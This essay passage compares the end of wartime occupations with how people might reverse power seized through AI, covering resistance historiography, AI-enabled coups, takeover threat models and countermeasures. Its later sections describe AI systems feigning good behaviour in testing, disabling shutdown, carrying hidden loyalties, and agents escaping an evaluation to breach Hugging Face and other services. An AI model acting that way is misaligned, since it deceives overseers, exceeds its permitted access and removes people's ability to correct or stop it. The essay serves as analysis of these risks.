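Credit for liberating Yugoslavia became part of its quarrel with Moscow. In May 1948 the Soviet leaders wrote that the Red Army had freed Belgrade and so made it possible for Tito's party to take power. Yugoslav histories later played down the Soviet role and said little about the Partisans' talks with the Germans in 1943. In 1973 the American writer Walter Roberts described these talks using German files, and the Yugoslav government protested.

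Yugoslavia's figure for its war dead, 1.7 million in its claim for reparations, was also far too high. A statistician who had worked on the number as a student later explained that it measured total population loss, including emigrants and babies never born. A 1964 government survey that recorded victims by name counted about 600,000, excluding those who had died on the Axis side, and officials kept the result secret for decades. In the 1980s, a Serbian and a Croatian researcher independently used census data to estimate the deaths, and each arrived at about a million.

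After communist rule ended, some Serbian politicians and writers replaced the Partisan story with a Chetnik one. In 2015 a Serbian court annulled Mihailović's 1946 conviction by a communist court because the trial had been unfair. The finding was reasonable, but it does not weaken the evidence in German records of his commanders' agreements.

### What historians have concluded

In 1975 Alan Milward, a British economic historian, asked whether resistance had been worth the men and equipment it used. He argued that in almost every case they would have been more useful elsewhere, and concluded that organised resistance was "seldom effective" and "almost always too costly". Lynch and Guirao report that he allowed two clear exceptions, the sabotage of French mines that produced wolfram (the ore of tungsten, a metal used in weapons) and the attack on the heavy water plant in Norway. The Norwegian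 example has become weaker, since Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb.

Milward's reasoning works better for aircraft than for people, since a farmer in central France in 1943 could not have joined Eisenhower's army instead of the Maquis. Milward also thought that falling productivity among French workers had reduced what Germany gained from France, a view that gives unarmed refusal some economic importance. Later economists confirmed that the occupation was very profitable for Germany, but did not go as far as Milward, who thought falling productivity would eventually have made it unsustainable.

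The Danish historian Jørgen Hæstrup was more favourable in 1978, arguing that resistance had influenced the war decisively, above all psychologically. Occupiers benefit greatly when people accept defeat as final, and strikes and illegal newspapers helped prevent that. According to Stuttaford, Kochanski considers the underground press one of the resistance's principal achievements and thinks BBC broadcasts helped create the idea of a national resistance, possibly before one existed. But Hæstrup's claim is hard to test because morale also rose with every Allied victory, and evidence that resisters changed public opinion does not prove that they decided the war.

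Evan Mawdsley finds that resistance did little to achieve the main Allied powers' strategic aims. With a few exceptions late in the war, it neither regained territory nor tied down front-line German troops. He also shows that British, Soviet and American leaders began with high hopes of popular rebellion, but within months came to see insurgents as helpers for large regular armies. Italy is a partial exception. Moorehead notes that Churchill and General Harold Alexander, the Allied commander there, credited the partisans with tying down six of 25 German divisions.

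Wieviorka (2019) argues in *The Resistance in Western Europe, 1940–1945* that national conditions helped to produce the resistance movements, but that the British and American role in their growth was "clearly preeminent". He points out that French attempts to hold ground alone, at the Vercors and Mont-Mouchet, ended in slaughter. He worked extensively in British and American archives, where outside help is easier to see than a village's decision to hide someone. Kochanski's judgement that resistance was useful but crucial only in intelligence is close to Wieviorka's and Mawdsley's.

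### Whether the correction went too far

In 1986 the French historian François Bédarida replied to Milward that to judge resistance only by its military effect was to misunderstand the war, because psychology, ideology and politics were part of the fighting. He accepted that battlefield defeat had caused Germany's collapse and that resisters could not have brought it about alone. His disagreement with Milward was therefore mainly about what besides military effect should count in judging resistance.

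Saving lives should count even when it did nothing to shorten the war, though a purely military account would leave it out. The boats that took Danish Jews to Sweden had almost no military value. Wieviorka estimates that resisters in Belgium, backed by London, helped 30,000 to 50,000 people escape compulsory labour. About three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, and Jacques Semelin attributes much of this to small acts of help by neighbours and strangers. Other causes included the size of the country and the date of the Allied landings.

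The evidence that resistance renewed politics is more mixed. France's National Council of the Resistance drew up a programme in March 1944 that shaped post-war social insurance and nationalisation, and the parties that had led the Italian resistance wrote much of the new constitution. But Kochanski sees little general effect on post-war politics. Moorehead observes that in Italy the resistance leader Ferruccio Parri soon lost the post of prime minister, and that a 1946 amnesty freed people imprisoned for collaboration while many partisans faced criminal charges.

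Some corrections were also too sweeping. Pierre Laborie argued in 2011 that films and popular histories had replaced the picture of a nation of resisters with an equally false one of a passive and selfish people. He was right to object, because the German files Paxton used are excellent evidence about ministers in Vichy but much weaker evidence about what a farmer's family thought or whom it sheltered.

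### Reading the sources

The reliability of a figure for what a resistance movement achieved depends first on who did the counting and whether they could have known the answer. German railwaymen could count broken rails far more reliably than partisans could count dead Germans. No known calculation supports the claim that the French Resistance was worth fifteen divisions.

Resistance movements grew quickly once the Allies were winning, so a membership figure from the spring of 1945 is little evidence of a movement's size in 1942. Figures compiled later, like the American lists of Filipino guerrillas, may include people who joined after the danger had passed. Interviews recorded decades afterwards can preserve things that nobody wrote down, but by then the witnesses have heard the national story many times.

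It also helps to ask what each source stood to gain, both for RAF chiefs who belittled sabotage and for partisan commanders who exaggerated it. Evidence is most convincing when it goes against the interests of the person giving it, as German counts of explosions on their own railways did.

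## What the occupations suggest about reversing control by AI systems

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the fall of twentieth-century dictatorships to ask whether people could recover from a seizure of power that relied on AI. The wartime occupations ended because outside powers were defeating Germany and Japan. If AI systems, or the people commanding them, controlled the whole world, there might be no outside power left to defeat them. These writers mostly discuss whole regimes rather than occupied countries, so comparisons with Paris or the Baltic forests extend their argument.

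### The argument from how past regimes ended

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, set out the basic argument in a book chapter that he summarised on Econlib (2005). He observes that the main totalitarian regimes, which demanded complete obedience from everyone they ruled, did not last very long. Military defeat ended Hitler's after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed controls in China after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes must be short-lived or whether a future one could learn to last longer.

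Caplan's answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders also believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the leaders learn may weaken their belief. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to defeat or overtake it, so Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

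Stephen Clare applies this reasoning to AI in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. He attributes the fall of past regimes to foreign competition, resistance at home and failed succession, and argues that AI might help a dictator overcome each one. It could give one state a decisive military lead, expose resisters before they organised, and carry out a dictator's wishes after he died. Clare's examples of regimes that foreign armies defeated are Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The first three lost the same war, so the four examples are not independent evidence.

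A regime or set of values is "locked in" when it has become extremely hard to reverse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals exactly and pursue them for millions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares this with constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people could copy them unchanged. Each generation still interprets an old text in its own way. An AI system could interpret and enforce the rules as well as store them, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could in effect copy an entire regime.

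None of these writers presents such an outcome as likely. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand. Clare puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, though he is very unsure of the figure. He assumes that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself would succeed only one time in twenty, partly because the rest of the world would resist. His low estimate therefore depends in part on an outside power existing and acting.

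### Dictators with AI and AI takeover

A person or small group might use obedient AI systems to seize and hold a country, or AI systems might take control themselves, against people's wishes, which is usually called an AI takeover. A liberator would face quite different problems in each case.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, examines how people could use AI to seize power. A head of state might insist on robot soldiers that put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company could have his AI engineers build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations, including systems the army buys. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers. The paper notes that plotters would not need to control the whole army,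 since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

An AI takeover would not need a human to plan it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such a system might behave well during testing to gain power later. By the time anyone noticed, it could have copied itself many times and disabled the means of shutting it down.

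A dictator with an AI army is much closer to the occupiers of the 1940s than an AI system in control would be. Other governments could bargain with him, and he would eventually die. If they captured him, he might order his forces to stop fighting. The German garrisons in Norway and Denmark and the Japanese garrison in Malaya laid down their arms because their governments had surrendered. Copies of an AI system running on thousands of computers might have no commander who could surrender for them all.

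A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Davidson and his co-authors warn that plotters might carry out a coup with AI systems that only pretended to obey them, and then lose power to those systems.

### Ruling without local staff

Germany relied on local officials and police to run the countries it occupied. In Forethought's account, even a dictator today relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. AI systems able to do all these jobs would end that dependence. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and a ruler with such systems could discard even the supporters who had helped him gain power.

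If this is right, a ruler could ignore most of the methods that unarmed resisters used in the 1940s. A ruler with automated schools could keep them running while the teachers were in prison camps, which Quisling could not do in Norway. Automated police would also be unlikely to change sides as the Paris police did in August 1944, unless someone altered their software.

Automated surveillance could also make reprisals less useful to a ruler. A ruler who could identify the saboteur would have less need to punish the neighbours, and so would give them less reason to fight. However, Clare notes that new technology might help resisters share information.

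All of this assumes that AI could replace nearly everyone. A ruler who still needed electricians or engineers in chip factories would have to persuade or force them to work, as Germany did with French railwaymen. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. They accept that robots would have to improve significantly to match people at every task. Refusing to work would therefore have the most effect while the ruler was still replacing people. Danish and Dutch officials gave way in small steps, which shows how easily people can miss such a period.

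### Who could intervene from outside

The Allies recruited and armed their forces in places where the Axis could not stop them, such as American factories and Soviet territory beyond the front. An AI-backed dictator who held only one country would at first leave other countries' industry and armies intact. Davidson and his co-authors fear that this would not last if he ruled the country leading in AI, because very rapid AI progress could give it extreme dominance over all the others.

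A rival state without comparable AI would be independent as long as its computer networks were secure, but it might be too weak or unwilling to fight. Germany never had a nuclear weapon, so the Allies could invade without risking the loss of whole cities in an hour. The Baltic partisans waited for a Western attack on the Soviet Union that never came, and from 1949 the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. Other governments would probably be at least as cautious about attacking a dictator who had seized control of a nuclear-armed state.

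A state with advanced AI of its own would have a better chance, but it might be less independent than it looked. Its systems could share a hidden loyalty or a dangerous fault with the ruler's, especially if both came from the same developer. A government that relied on compromised AI for its intelligence could be deceived as London was in the Englandspiel, but on a much larger scale.

Several proposals would make an independent power more likely to survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for whatever course AI development takes,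 instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. This would help against a dictator abroad, but much less against a coup in Washington.

People might also use one AI system against another. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, discusses specialised programs that he calls "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer" AI. He considers them speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too. A forum post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, criticises the more hopeful view that AI systems sharing human aims could fight as hard as hostile ones, so the outcome would depend on how many were on each side. MacAskill and Moorhouse find no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI, so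 it would be difficult to know which side a system would take.

### People who still control the power and the chips

Technicians who can cut the electricity to a data centre resemble the French railwaymen, who worked inside the system they disrupted, more closely than they resemble an outside power like the Red Army. Their position is strong as long as an AI system runs in a few known places and still needs people to maintain it. AI companies are building emergency shutdowns, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

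Vermeer, of the American research institute RAND, asks what the United States could do on its own if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. One possibility is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. He estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings might protect many computers, and the loss of electricity could cripple the people trying to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

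Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. That would slow the AI's spread, but the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. It would also severely disrupt essential services. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable once an AI has spread this far, so prevention matters most.

Developers faced much smaller versions of this problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), they roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents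 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and began containing them. Anthropic, another developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. As far as the public accounts show, both developers still controlled their models and the computers running them, so they could intervene without an outside power. In September the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which might help each side tell an escaped system from a deliberate attack.

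The Allies knew in 1944 that Germany was occupying France, but governments attacked by AI agents may not know who is responsible, and their response could depend on whom they blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents had already spread so widely.

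### Deterring a rival before it can dominate

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want states to act earlier. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, assumes that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it became strong enough to dominate everyone else. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would gain much by racing for supremacy. To reduce the danger of war, the three suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, let one another see what happens in data centres, and build them far from large populations.

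The aim is to keep several independent powers in existence so that nobody has to be rescued later. One weakness, suggested by wartime sabotage, is that a state would have to judge how close its rival was to success. The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, and Britain was slow to take the V-2 seriously. AI projects could be even harder to judge if much of their progress came from software, which aerial photographs can't show.

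Deterrence would also be weaker against plotters inside a leading AI company, who might care little about a foreign threat to their country's data centres. It would be weaker against an AI system escaping, too, because that might happen even if no government had decided to take the risk.

### Whether a rescuer would leave

A liberator may stay, as the Soviet Union did in Poland. A state would probably need powerful AI to defeat an AI-backed ruler, and it could then use that AI to stay. Davidson and his co-authors write about coups, but their reasoning applies here too, because a liberator with automated soldiers and officials would also have little need for local people.

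In Yugoslavia and Java, armed people could make foreign rule difficult to maintain. Armed residents would have less influence over a liberator that risked few of its own soldiers and needed few local workers. Their best protection might then be a second outside power that the liberator had to respect.

Clare sees a similar danger in prevention. Countries may need strong international institutions to control dangerous technology, but a dictator who captured one could gain power over the world without conquering it. He thinks the trade-off is difficult and does not claim to know the right balance.

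### Objections to the comparison

Experts disagree about whether AI systems could ever take control in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some who think human extinction is a plausible result, and others who find such outcomes implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A takeover would require those abilities, a tendency to use them against people, and access to systems through which the AI could do serious harm.

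According to the report published in February, AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough and often failed at longer tasks. That assessment now seems partly out of date, because hundreds of agents worked together outside their permitted limits in the attack on Hugging Face. But temporarily escaping supervision is much easier than permanently preventing people from regaining control, and the attack is not evidence that any current system could do the second.

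Loss of control might also be gradual. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose some control without any AI system gaining it. For example, the people of a city would lose some control if their food supply depended on software that nobody could repair, even if the software had no aims of its own. The paper also discusses work by Jan Kulveit and others on how economies, cultures and states could slowly stop serving human preferences as AI does more of the work in them.

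In that case, an outside army would have no identifiable occupier to defeat, and rival states might be losing control in the same way. Denmark's gradual concessions between 1940 and 1943 would be a better comparison than the liberation of Paris. A gradual process would give people many chances to reverse course, but it would also make it hard for them to agree on when they had to do so.

The historical evidence is also limited, because the same two national defeats ended nearly all of the wartime occupations. These cases show that resistance movements rarely expelled a strong occupier within a few years, but they cannot establish the broader claim that entrenched control is rarely undone without an outside power. Clare's own account includes regimes that relaxed or collapsed from within.

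Among the countries Germany had occupied, the Baltic states are the clearest exception because they regained independence without a foreign invasion. Soviet rule ended there after a new generation of leaders in Moscow changed the system and began to lose control of it. A regime whose AI systems kept its original goals fixed might never have such leaders.
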